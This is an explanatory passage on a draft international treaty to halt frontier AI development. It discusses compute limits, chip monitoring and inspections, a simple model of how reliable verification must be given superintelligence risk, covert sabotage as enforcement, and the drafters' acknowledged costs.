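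Nobody knows how much computing is dangerous, and proposed limits differ greatly. Keep the Future Human gives an example that begins with a pause ordered by the US government and limits training to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. Better methods also produce more capable systems with the same computing, so any fixed limit becomes less effective every year. The draft treaty therefore restricts research too.

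Inspectors could monitor chips more easily than research. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, and the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and informants to detect a new training method, because a single researcher can keep it in memory.

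How reliable verification has to be depends on the risk from superintelligence. In the example, let q be the chance that a rival cheats and succeeds. At a 10% risk, an agreement is worth 40 − 86q, which beats proceeding as long as q is below 58%. At a 6% risk, q has to be below about 14%. Governments that estimate a higher risk can therefore accept weaker inspections, and some apparent disagreements about verification are actually about the risk.

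Enforcement could also make verification harder. The treaty allows its members to disrupt forbidden projects. Barrett and Baum warn that covert attacks may slow a project for a while but give its leaders more reason to hide it. They cite the Stuxnet virus, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

The drafters accept major downsides, including lost benefits, disruption to financial markets and some added danger of authoritarian control, and they acknowledge that governments lack the will to sign. They also expect verification to get harder as chips spread and methods improve. A government undecided about a treaty could still start registering chips and training inspectors now. In the example's terms, it would lose little by doing so if the risk is 1%, and if the risk is 10% or 20%, it would preserve an option that may not be available later.
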